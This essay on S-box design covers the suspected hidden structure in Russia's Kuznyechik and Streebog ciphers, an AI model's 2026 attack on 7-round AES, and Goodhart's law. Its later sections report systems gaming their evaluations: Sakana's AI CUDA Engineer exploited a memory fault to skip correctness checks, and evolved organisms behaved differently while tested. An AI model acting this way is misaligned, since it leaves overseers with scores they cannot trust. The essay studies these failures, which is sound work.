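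- The table should satisfy as few quadratic and cubic equations as possible. It satisfies no quadratic equations and 441 independent cubic ones.
- No input should map to itself.

The figure of 441 is the minimum possible (697 possible terms minus 256 conditions). By this measure π is no more algebraic than a random table. Shishkin and Marshalko wrote that "no secret structure was enforced during construction of the S-box."

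The DDT is already evidence against a purely random draw. A differential uniformity of 8 occurs in about one in 72,000 random permutations, so a search could easily find one. But π's table contains only 25 entries of 8, whereas a random table would have about 103. Biryukov and colleagues put the combined probability at about 2^−82.7 and drew the same three conclusions as for Skipjack, this time about differential properties.

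### A common scale for anomalies

Bonnetain, Perrin and Tian (2019), in *Anomalies and Vector Space Search*, turned this kind of calculation into a general measure called the anomaly. If a property has an anomaly of *a*, about one random S-box in 2^*a* should have it. An anomaly of 1 or 2 is unremarkable, but one of 50 is very hard to explain by chance. They calculated separate anomalies for the DDT, the LAT and the boomerang connectivity table.

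Perrin (2020), in *ISO Update*, lists results for several kinds of S-box. The figures below show how rarely a random table would do at least as well.

| S-box | Origin | Differential | Linear | Boomerang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | field inversion | 7,382.1 | 3,329.4 | 9,000.1 |
| Kalyna, first table | hill climbing | 104.2 | 235.8 | 29.7 |
| Kuznyechik and Streebog | disputed | 80.6 | 34.4 | 14.2 |
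| Skipjack | unknown | 0.2 | 54.4 | 1.0 |
| MD2, an old hash function | random | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The AES figures cannot be literal probabilities. There are about 2^1684 permutations of 8 bits, and the AES S-box is one of them, so none of its properties can be rarer than one in 2^1684. The larger figures come from treating the table entries as independent, and they show only that the AES S-box is very far from random.

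Kalyna's table came from a search, and it is more anomalous than π, Kuznyechik's table, on all three measures. So an analyst who sees a high anomaly of this kind can conclude that something improved the scores, but not whether it was a search or a formula. To find a formula, the analyst has to look for one directly.

A table can also be anomalous because it is unusually weak. One of the fixed tables in Twofish, a finalist in the AES competition, looks random on its differential and linear properties, but its boomerang properties are so poor that only about one random table in 2^33.8 would do as badly. Its designers built it from smaller tables and could not have checked this, since the boomerang connectivity table dates from 2018, two decades after Twofish.

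### Finding the structure

Biryukov, Perrin and Udovenko found the first structure in π by drawing its LAT as an image, with one pixel per entry, coloured by absolute value. They saw faint vertical lines. To sharpen the lines, they counted how often the table matched a shifted copy of itself. The positions of the lines form a set of 16 masks closed under XOR.

They then relabelled the rows and columns to bring those 16 masks together, which amounts to applying a linear change to the inputs and outputs of π. A 16-by-16 block of the LAT then contained only zeros, apart from the trivial entry in the corner, whereas only about one entry in ten is zero in a random table. Every entry in a stripe next to the block had an absolute value between 4 and 12.

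They used this pattern to rebuild π from five 4-bit tables, two multiplications in a field of 16 elements, a switch and two linear layers. The new description let them build a circuit 2.5 times smaller and 8 times faster than before. But the parts were weak. One of the 4-bit tables has an input difference that always produces the same output difference, which is the worst possible differential behaviour.

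*Exponential S-Boxes* (Perrin and Udovenko, 2017) presented a second decomposition, which linked π to the S-box of BelT, the Belarusian standard. BelT's designers had openly based their table on powers of a field element. The link was untidy, and Perrin and Udovenko suspected that a simpler structure lay behind both decompositions.

### TKlog

Perrin (2019), in *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, found the simpler structure and called it TKlog, after the Russian committee and the logarithm the structure uses.

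The arithmetic takes place in the field with 256 elements, where addition is XOR. This field contains a smaller field, V, with 16 elements. Every nonzero element of the large field is a power of one element, α, so each nonzero input can be written as α^ℓ. Grouping these inputs by i, the remainder when ℓ is divided by 17, gives 17 groups of 15. Each group consists of the nonzero elements of V multiplied by α^i.

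The outputs divide up by addition instead. XORing a constant into every member of V gives a block of 16 values, and 16 such blocks cover all the possible outputs. For i from 1 to 16, π sends the whole of group i into a single block. Perrin and Bonnetain (2019), in *Russian Style (Lack of) Randomness*, write this as

$$\pi\big(\alpha^{i+17j}\big) = \kappa(16-i) \oplus \big(\alpha^{17}\big)^{s(j)}.$$

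Here κ(16 − i) selects the block, and s selects the position within it. s is a shuffle of the numbers 0 to 14 and is the same for all 16 groups. Each block has one value left over, and the remaining inputs, which are zero and the nonzero members of V, map to these 16 values.

The published table shows the effect. Since α is the number 2, the inputs 2 and 4 belong to groups 1 and 2. Their outputs are 221 and 207, which XOR to 18. Multiplying both inputs by one nonzero member of V gives 45 and 90, whose outputs, 1 and 19, also XOR to 18. The result is 18 for all 15 nonzero members of V.

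These 15 cases don't fall in one entry of the DDT because the difference between the two inputs changes from pair to pair, from 6 for the first to 119 for the second. None of the five criteria in the designers' memo would detect the pattern either, although two of them were algebraic. TKlog is therefore a structure in a national standard that the design criteria did not measure, whether or not the designers knew about it.

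### Could it have arisen by chance?

There are only about 2^82.6 TKlog permutations of 8 bits, so the probability that a random permutation is one of them is about 2^−1601. On a web page about the result, *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, Perrin compares this to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row.

The designers maintained that the structure was a coincidence. They argued, among other things, that a structure will appear if you optimise the differential and linear properties. That could be true of some searches, such as McLaughlin and Clark's annealing program, which reached known algebraic families at 5 bits, where perhaps no other tables score as well. But it does not fit the search that the designers described. At a meeting in April 2019, Shishkin said that they had drawn the tables independently at random and checked their properties afterwards. Even if they had drawn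 2^80 tables, more than they could possibly have tested, the chance that at least one was a TKlog would be about 2^−1521, and choosing among the tables afterwards could not raise that chance.

(The minutes also record that the designers chose each table one byte at a time and checked only at the end whether it was a permutation. Taken literally, this would succeed about once in 2^364 attempts, so the minutes may have garbled the answer. Perrin's slides report that the designers privately described a standard shuffle, which always gives a permutation.)

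A better objection is that analysts spent years looking for patterns in π and would have reported any structure they found, not only this one. Shishkin argued that almost any S-box has some such partition. By Perrin's account, the other side also added up the sizes of the published structured families of 8-bit permutations, including affine-equivalent versions, and got about 2^1488. They argued in an ISO document that this number "is approaching" the number of all 8-bit permutations, about 2^1684, so structure was normal. Perrin replied that their total is smaller by a factor of about 2^196.

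Another test, which needs no list of families, is how short a program can produce π. Programmers competed to write the shortest one, and one of them needed only 78 bytes of machine code, or 624 bits. There are fewer than 2^625 programs of that length or shorter. Perrin (2019) points out in *Streebog and Kuznyechik* that at most one random permutation in 2^1059 can therefore have a program that short.

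The argument holds because nobody designed ordinary machine code around this S-box. If someone invented a programming language in which π takes a single instruction, the count in that language would prove nothing. Perrin gives a similar warning about measures tailored to one table. Counting how many entries agree with π would make π look unique, but any other table would look just as unique if the entries were compared with that table instead.

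The evidence rules out the independent random draws that Shishkin described in 2019. It fits the earlier accounts somewhat better. The 2013 talk mentioned keeping the number of operations low, which is hard with a random table and easier with a structured one, and the 2014 recollection mentioned building blocks. So the designers, or someone who supplied the table to them, may have used TKlog so that π would take fewer operations to compute. That motive would be harmless, but it does not explain why they later denied using any structure. In October 2019, Perrin met a man said to be the designer, who still maintained that π was random and said that he had lost the program that generated it.

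### The discussion in the standards bodies

The dispute mattered because both algorithms were candidates for international use. The Internet Engineering Task Force had already published the specifications of both. The international standards organisation ISO had adopted Streebog in October 2018 and was considering Kuznyechik.

*Meeting Report for the Discussion on Kuznyechik and Streebog* (Yoshida and Hammell, 2019) records the discussion in ISO's cryptography group. Experts from Denmark, Austria, the United Kingdom, the United States, France and Germany asked for an explanation or more time. Kan Yasuda of Japan recalled that the draft standard once had an empty section where the S-box should have been described, and that the editor later said the table was random.

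Shishkin replied that Perrin's results contained no attack, that the team had not known of the structure, and that they would have changed the S-box if they had. He also argued that Russia uses the algorithms to protect its own classified information, so it would be "dumb" to weaken them. The cryptographer Tanja Lange answered that the United States had recommended that its own government use Dual EC, a random-number generator now widely thought to contain a backdoor.

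Several critics' statements were more cautious than the headlines. Stephan Krenn of Austria said the experts were not alleging an intentional backdoor and wanted time to study the property. Orr Dunkelman of Israel did not think the designers had planted one, but noted that special properties of an S-box can help an attacker. Tomer Ashur of Belgium praised Perrin's paper but had reservations about its probability claims.

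The Russian delegation asked why ISO was scrutinizing an unbroken cipher while it kept SHA-1, a hash function that researchers had already broken. The complaint about consistency was fair, but it did not explain the S-box. InfoTeCS, a Russian company, argued in the press that the S-boxes of AES and SHA-3 are not random either. Perrin replied that their designers had never claimed they were random. The AES designers published their goals, their reason for choosing field inversion and the purpose of the affine map that follows it. They also noted that users who suspected a trapdoor could replace the table, because an average one would probably be good enough.

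The group postponed Kuznyechik and opened a six-month study. The group asked whether anyone knew of an attack on either algorithm, and how likely TKlog or any other structure was to appear in a table generated by a stated method. In January 2020, Perrin summed up the position at ISO as good for Streebog and bad for Kuznyechik. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Encryption algorithms* (2021), an amendment to the block cipher standard, covers the Chinese cipher SM4, and its title does not mention Kuznyechik. Both algorithms remained standards in Russia, where much hardware and software already used them.

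### Structure without an attack

Some commentators inferred intent from the structure alone. Schneier on Security's *Cryptanalyzing a Pair of Russian Encryption Algorithms* (2019) called the S-box "almost certainly an intentional backdoor". But Perrin, who had found the structure, wrote on his web page, "I have not found an attack leveraging these properties," and said he did not know whether there was a backdoor.

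He was concerned because Arnaud Bannier had shown that one type of backdoored cipher needs an S-box that sends additive blocks to other additive blocks. Anyone who knows the blocks can then follow them through the cipher. π has additive blocks among its outputs, but its input blocks come from multiplication. Perrin's *Structure in the S-box of the Russian algorithms (RFC 6986, RFC 7801)* (2019) gives this mismatch as the reason the known backdoor does not apply to π.

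Streebog needs more study than Kuznyechik on this point. Its designers specified its linear layer as a 64-by-64 matrix of bits, but analysts found that it is an 8-by-8 matrix over the same field that π uses. The S-box and the linear layer therefore both interact with the same groups and blocks, and Perrin had not fully worked out how. In AES, field inversion also respects the multiplicative groups, but the affine map after it breaks the pattern, so AES avoids this overlap.

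Perrin advised people not to use either algorithm until the designers explained their process. That advice doesn't depend on finding an attack. If the designers gave a false account of how they made one component, outsiders have less reason to trust what they say about the others. Analysts have also spent years recovering information the designers could have published from the start.

Since then, nobody appears to have published an attack that uses TKlog, though researchers are still studying Kuznyechik in other ways. *Extended c-differential distinguishers of full 9 and reduced-round Kuznyechik cipher* (2025) applies a generalised form of differential cryptanalysis to all nine rounds, but it leaves out the key that the real cipher XORs in before the first round. Its distinguishers also only tell the cipher apart from a random permutation and do not recover the key.

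## 2026: an AI model makes use of the algebra in the AES S-box

The AES designers published the formula behind the cipher's S-box, so nobody had to reconstruct it, as Perrin did with TKlog. Nyberg warned in 1993 that such formulas might help an attacker, but for about 25 years this one was of little use against AES. In July 2026, an AI model used the formula to speed up an attack on a shortened version of the cipher.

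### Inversion, then an affine map

The S-box treats each byte as an element of the field with 256 elements. It replaces the element with its inverse and then applies a fixed affine map. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, write this as

$$S(t) = L(t^{-1}) \oplus 99,$$

where L is an invertible linear map on the eight bits. Zero has no inverse, so the first step leaves it as zero. For the input 2, the inverse is 141, because 2 times 141 is 1 in this field. L turns 141 into 20, and 20 ⊕ 99 gives the output, 119.

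The designers chose this construction for its properties and did not evolve the table. Its differential uniformity follows from a short calculation. Suppose two inputs x and x ⊕ a have inverses that differ by c. If neither input is zero, then

$$c = x^{-1} \oplus (x\oplus a)^{-1} = \frac{a}{x(x \oplus a)}, \quad\text{so}\quad x^2 \oplus ax \oplus \frac{a}{c} = 0.$$

A quadratic equation has at most two solutions. The inputs 0 and a add two more solutions for a single value of c, which makes that entry of the DDT a 4. The affine map only relabels the output differences, so every row for a nonzero input difference has one 4, 126 entries of 2 and 129 zeros. A theorem about sums over finite fields limits the LAT entries to 16, which gives the nonlinearity of 112. No known 8-bit permutation beats either score.

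Nasr and Carlini give two reasons for the design. It provably resists differential cryptanalysis, and a formula this simple leaves little room to hide a trapdoor.

The affine map removes some of the structure of inversion. Inversion commutes with squaring, which is linear on the bits, so squaring an input also squares its inverse. *Linear Self-Symmetries of Inverse-Based S-boxes* (2026) proves that the finished AES table commutes with no linear map except the identity, so it has no counterpart to the rotation symmetry of SHA-3's 5-bit table. But the affine map is public, so an attacker can undo it and work with the inversion underneath.

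### One key byte fewer

AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has ten rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much protection the full cipher has. The fastest attack on seven rounds with 2^105 chosen plaintexts dated from 2013, when Derbez, Fouque and Jean reduced the running time to the equivalent of 2^99 encryptions. Trying every key would take 2^128.

They use a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker takes 256 inputs that differ in one byte and looks at one byte of each result after four rounds. In principle, these 256 output bytes could form any of 2^2048 sequences, but Demirci and Selçuk showed in 2008 that four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them. The attacker lists the possible sequences in advance, and later work made that list much shorter. The attacker then guesses enough key bytes to strip the outer rounds from real ciphertexts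 and checks whether the resulting sequence is on the list.

In 2010, Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir noticed that one of the guessed bytes only changes the order of the 256 values. They compared the values without regard to order, so they had to guess only the other nine bytes.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found a way to remove one of the nine bytes. This byte acts through an S-box, so it does more than reorder the values. However, the S-box is built from inversion, which lets an attacker rewrite the unknown byte's effect as a scaling and a shift of the whole collection. The model devised a fingerprint that stays the same under any scaling and shift, much as a triangle keeps its angles when you enlarge or move it, so the attacker can compare fingerprints without knowing the byte. Nasr and Carlini call this a Möbius bridge.

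Removing a byte cuts the number of guesses by a factor of 256, but computing the fingerprint takes work, and the simplest method cancelled the whole gain. The model found several shortcuts that reduce the running time to 2^91.4 by a simple count and 2^89.3 by a finer one, making the attack about 200 to 800 times faster.

Nasr and Carlini also timed the main parts of both attacks on the same machine. The new attack was about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published, but only about 115 times faster after they made the same programming improvements to the 2013 attack. So the algebra of the S-box probably accounts for a factor of one or two hundred, and better programming for the rest.

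The attack still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), a plain-language walkthrough, estimates that just streaming that much data at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years.

### Finding it and checking it

According to Anthropic, the model's early runs ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find because AES "is the most-studied block cipher in existence". A researcher told it to stop looking for easy results and to stay on AES, and three days later it had found the main idea. The search took about a week and cost roughly $100,000. Two researchers who were not experts in cryptography then spent nearly a month checking the result.

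Nasr and Carlini checked the attack in parts because nobody can run all 2^89 steps. Ordinary algebra shows that the right key always produces a matching fingerprint, but it is harder to show that wrong keys rarely do. A proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, gives a very strong bound on false matches, but it applies only to the complete fingerprint and assumes that wrong keys produce random values. The attack stores a shortened fingerprint, so its expected rate of false matches is based on measurements. In one test, they tried all 2^32 values of four key bytes, and only the correct one matched.

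They also ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried. On real seven-round AES-128 they recovered 50 keys out of 50, using knowledge of the key to skip the two steps that are too large to run. These checks are good evidence that the method works. The exact running time is less certain because it depends on how one counts the smaller operations.

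Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a closely related idea at almost the same time. In *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, they also used inversion to speed up the 2013 attack. They submitted their paper on 29 July, the day after Anthropic announced its result, too soon for it to have been a response. They write that the properties of inversion were well studied, but that their use in attacks of this kind had "surprisingly remained unexamined".

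### Three rounds of margin

The result does not affect full AES. The best attacks on all ten rounds of AES-128 under a single unknown key are only about four times faster than trying every key. Attacks with a much larger speedup reach at most seven rounds, which leaves a security margin of three rounds.

This margin also protects against properties that nobody measured. The AES designers could not have included a criterion for the new fingerprint, because the type of attack it improves appeared about ten years after they designed the cipher. Adding rounds takes less foresight, because any regularity an attacker uses must then survive another layer of S-boxes, another mixing step and another round key.

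Nasr and Carlini explain that the same trick cannot remove a second key byte. All the other bytes pass through at least one mixing step before the point of comparison, and mixing four bytes together destroys the simple relation between them. The algebra therefore helps the attacker get across one S-box but not a whole round.

The margin reflects only the attacks that people have tried, and it depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. Mazelet and Naya-Plasencia (2026), in *Improved Related-Key Attacks on AES-192*, note that attacks on all rounds of AES-192 and AES-256, the versions with longer keys, have existed since 2009. These attacks assume that the attacker can obtain texts encrypted under several keys related in a known way. They are highly impractical and mainly exploit the way these versions derive their round keys, but in that setting the extra rounds were not enough to prevent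 them.

### Will AI reach the full ciphers?

Aumasson (2026), who co-designed the hash function BLAKE3, expects that LLMs won't break symmetric cryptography. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, he thinks the more important finding may be that the model found nothing stronger against AES. He argues that ciphers and hash functions of this type have no overall mathematical structure to exploit, that nearly all attacks on them are forms of differential cryptanalysis, and that experts have already studied these attacks thoroughly. He makes an exception for designs that are algebraic throughout, such as the hash function Poseidon.

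Aumasson quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who takes a similar view. Green calls these ciphers "very messy" and robust, because their designers deliberately made them hard to untangle. He doubts that applying many more hours of intelligence to them will change this.

The argument about structure fits BLAKE3, a long sequence of additions, rotations and XORs, better than it fits AES, whose only nonlinear part has a one-line formula. But it does fit what happened when the new attack reached the mixing step. The evidence for the argument from past scrutiny is more mixed. The relation behind the bridge takes about ten lines of algebra, and experts had missed its use in this attack since 2013. But the gain was modest, as one would expect if earlier work had already found the large gains. In the session that produced the idea, the model was asked for a whole new family of attacks on the level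 of differential cryptanalysis, according to instructions published by Anthropic (2026). It improved an existing family instead.

In November, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) reported a further thirteen practical results on reduced versions in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* The AI use cost less than $1,000, not counting the computers that ran the attacks. The AI agents found a collision, meaning two messages with the same hash, for a six-round version of Keccak, the design behind SHA-3. This solved a public challenge that had been open since 2011. They also found a collision for a hash function built from seven-round AES-128, in nine seconds on a laptop. Finding this collision is much easier than recovering a key, because the hash function has no secret key and the attacker could also choose its starting value.

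Less familiar designs seem more vulnerable. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested five models on 191 tasks, mostly based on candidates for American standards. Each model broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes that had no previously known practical attack.

The most serious announcement gave the fewest details. On 2 December 2026, the NSA called for an immediate move to newer encryption. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the call followed private warnings from AI companies. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

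Nothing public connects these weaknesses to S-boxes or to AES. The two companies recommend moving to the American post-quantum standards, which they say rest on different mathematics. Those standards replace public-key algorithms, such as those used for digital signatures, not AES. This suggests that the weaknesses are in public-key cryptography, but the companies do not say so in their statement.

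### What this means for searched tables

Supporters of searched S-boxes, such as Kuznetsov and colleagues, had argued that algebraic structure might one day help an attacker, and they now have an example. The differential uniformity and nonlinearity of the AES S-box do not reveal the relation that the model used. A table evolved from a random start would almost certainly lack it.

But the example does not show that searched tables are safer. The rest of the attack does not depend on inversion, so it should work about as well against AES with an evolved table. The attacker would only have to guess the ninth byte again, which would take at most 256 times more work. The cipher would also lose some of its proven resistance to differential and linear attacks, because evolved tables have worse scores. The new attack does not reach even the eighth round, but a designer worried about it could add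 an eleventh, which would make encryption about 10 percent slower.

Anthropic reports that the same model also attacked ciphers without algebraic S-boxes. It found a practical way to recover keys from 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, whose tables came from a search. Earlier published attacks on those six rounds needed more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts. Anthropic has not said whether the new attack uses any property of the tables. The model also recovered keys from 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices that has no S-boxes, in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds took 2^86 steps. A fairer comparison would put the same effort into attacking two versions of one cipher, one with an algebraic table and one with an evolved table, but nobody appears to have published one.

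## 1996 to 2026: how selection on a score treats what the score leaves out

When designers choose among candidates by a score, one of three things can happen to a property outside the score. It can stay at its chance level, as the differential uniformity of Skipjack's S-box did while its linear properties became much better than chance. It can get worse because the score improves at its expense, as criterion S-4 did when Kwangjo Kim built s2DES to satisfy the avalanche criterion. Or it can result from the construction itself, as the relation that the 2026 attack uses results from field inversion in AES.

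It matters which of these has happened. If a property is at chance level, designers can estimate it by sampling random candidates. A trade-off gets worse as selection gets stricter. If a property comes from the construction, every candidate built that way has it, so generating more won't remove it.

Suppose that a score and a property it leaves out both follow bell curves across the candidates, with a correlation of r. On average, the best-scoring of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and its unscored property is 3.24r standard deviations above that property's own mean. If r is 0, the property stays at its mean on average. If r is −0.3, it falls about one standard deviation below, which is worse than in about five out of six candidates. If r is +0.3, it rises by the same amount.

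### Selecting on a noisy score

S-box scores are exact, so anyone who recomputes a table's nonlinearity gets the same number. Scores for AI systems usually contain some luck, because they depend on which questions are in the test, who grades the answers and what the model happens to write in that run. Selecting on a noisy score causes a problem even if the score leaves nothing out.

Suppose that

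$$\text{score} = \text{value} + \text{error},$$

where value and error are independent and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The standard deviation of the score is then √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average only half of the 4.6 is value and the other half is error. A designer who could see the value directly would have found a candidate worth 3.2, but the noisy score finds one worth 2.3.

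Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both averages are zero, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value} \mid \text{score}=s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{value})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{value})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

The winner is still far better than an average candidate, and selecting from more candidates continues to help. With a million candidates, the best score rises to 6.9 and the winner's average value to 3.4. But the winning score overstates the winner's value. The best of 1,000 would average only 2.3 on a held-out test, because that test played no part in the selection and has a fresh error.

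Repeating the measurement therefore exposes noise but not what the criteria left out. Measuring an S-box again by the same criteria only confirms its scores, so analysts have to measure something else to find the omission.

The conclusion that more selection helps depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model and finds that errors that follow a bell curve do little harm. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values, then among the highest scores, a higher score tends to go with a lower value.

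A rare bug in the scoring program can also make a search over more candidates produce a worse result. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000, regardless of its value, triggers a bug that adds 100 to its score. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then has an average value of about 1.6. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that at least one triggers the bug and wins is 63 percent, and the winner's average value falls to about 1.0.

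### Goodhart's law

According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which Gao and colleagues trace to a 1996 work by Keith Hoskin.

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four types, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. The basketball example below is from *Embedded Agency*, and the two examples about long answers are from Gao and colleagues.

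| Type | Why the score and the goal separate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score only partly reflects the goal, so selection also favours whatever else affects the score. | A coach picks basketball players by height alone. |
| Extremal | A relation that holds for ordinary candidates fails for extreme ones. | Longer answers are better, but only up to a point. |
| Causal | The score and the goal go together without the score causing the goal. | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. |
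| Adversarial | Someone games the score. | A dishonest designer picks a leaky S-box that has the best nonlinearity. |

The example with 1,000 candidates is regressional. Real cases are harder to classify. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on testing language models, treats the four types as possible explanations that need evidence of a mechanism. A high score despite poor quality is only a symptom. In s2DES, for example, a proof explains the loss of S-4 but not the loss of S-6.

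### A circuit that used more than its wiring

Evolved hardware is an early and well-documented example of a search using something its designer had not specified. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment, first presented in 1996, on a chip whose logic cells software can rewire. The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone with 100 cells and no clock. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

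Thompson wrote each candidate as a string of 1,800 bits, loaded it onto the real chip and played it five bursts of each tone. The fitness function measured how far the average output voltage differed between the two tones. Earlier attempts failed because they recorded only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, which gave the search too little guidance. Scoring an S-box by its nonlinearity alone has a similar problem. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations of 50 candidates over two to three weeks, and the final circuit separated the tones perfectly.

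Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed by fixing their outputs at constant values. Only 32 of the 100 mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of them still made the circuit work much worse, even though none of its neighbours used the result it computed. Thompson suggested that such cells affected the others through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

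The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved, but began to make errors at 23.5 °C and 43 °C. When Thompson loaded it into a different corner of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7 percent, a fairly small loss for a circuit that relied on effects outside its wiring. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 percent of perfect fitness in the new corner, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

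The fitness function did not reward or penalise any of this. Circuits could use the chip's physical effects, and those that did scored well. Thompson proposed widening the test by running every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This would cover only the conditions Thompson thought to include, and Thompson acknowledged that it might not work.

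### Evolved programs and the tests they passed

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories of surprising results from evolutionary searches, chosen from 90 submissions as "greatest hits". The stories therefore show what can happen but not how often it does.

Some of the searches failed only because the score left something out. A search for lens designs beat two earlier families of solutions by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick because nobody had thought to limit the thickness. This is the closest parallel to S-boxes, because the score correctly measured what it covered.

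In other cases, the test itself was faulty. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used an evolutionary program to repair broken sorting software, and tested whether the output was in order. The resulting software always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Some of them applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so it recorded the force as zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft, so these controllers got perfect scores.

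Charles Ofria's experiment with simulated organisms that copy themselves is more relevant to safety tests. Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to copy faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The copying rate rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms that stopped copying when they received those inputs passed the test, then copied quickly outside it.

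Ofria next gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms used their speed-up only part of the time. One that used it half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and half of its surviving descendants would copy faster. The problem ended only when Ofria tracked copying rates in the normal environment and removed fast lineages there.

An S-box cannot pass a test by behaving differently while it is being tested, because it is a fixed table that always gives the same output for the same input. For a system that responds to its surroundings, selection by a test can favour behaviour that occurs only during the test. This happened with Ofria's organisms without any plan to deceive, because the test removed the ones that behaved the same way everywhere.

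### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

Similar faults appeared when researchers replaced random mutations with language models. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard software library.

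Outsiders could not reproduce some of the speed-ups. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code. This let some kernels avoid the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company confirmed the fault and wrote that evolutionary search with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

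The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists known tricks that show how a fault of this kind can work. The lab maintains KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks. Some submitted kernels did nothing, and the checker read their output from memory that the evaluation had already used. If that memory still held the right answer, an empty kernel would look correct and extremely fast.

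In a later study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Sakana's researchers ran a revised system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times after they excluded tasks with known loopholes. Some kernels that exploited loopholes had apparent speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. These figures come from the new run, so they don't show how much of the February result was false.

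The researchers also built a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel with several kinds of input. On this benchmark, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch on the forward pass, which computes a network's output. So the search produced useful programs, but the original evaluation had exaggerated the gains. As in the example of the rare bug, the highest scores were the most likely to be false.

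### Fixed and adapted attacks on image classifiers

A score can also come from testing against known attacks. In the 2010s, researchers found that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it, and many groups proposed defences. They usually tested a defence by running known attacks against it. A defence can pass such a test by disrupting how those attacks work, even if the classifier is still easy to fool.

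Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine such defences from a single conference in 2018. They adapted attacks to each defence and broke six completely and one partially. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen more and got around all of them. By then most designers had tried to adapt their own attacks to their defences, so old attacks alone don't explain the failures. Adapting an attack well takes effort, and designers may have less reason than an outsider to keep trying.

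These results are old, and the counts do not give a failure rate for AI defences in general, because the researchers did not choose the defences at random. The results resemble the case of s2DES, whose designer had also considered the right kind of attack.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. People cannot grade millions of answers, so the reward model's score is a proxy for their judgement. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the effects of optimising that proxy harder.

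Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then optimised a language model against each proxy using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to write answers that score higher.

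They measured how far optimisation had moved the answers from those of the original model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling, it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With d = √KL, the gold score R, measured from the original model's average, closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

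where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve rises, peaks at d = α/(2β), and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The proxy score keeps rising after the gold score has started to fall, so a developer who sees only the proxy gets no warning.

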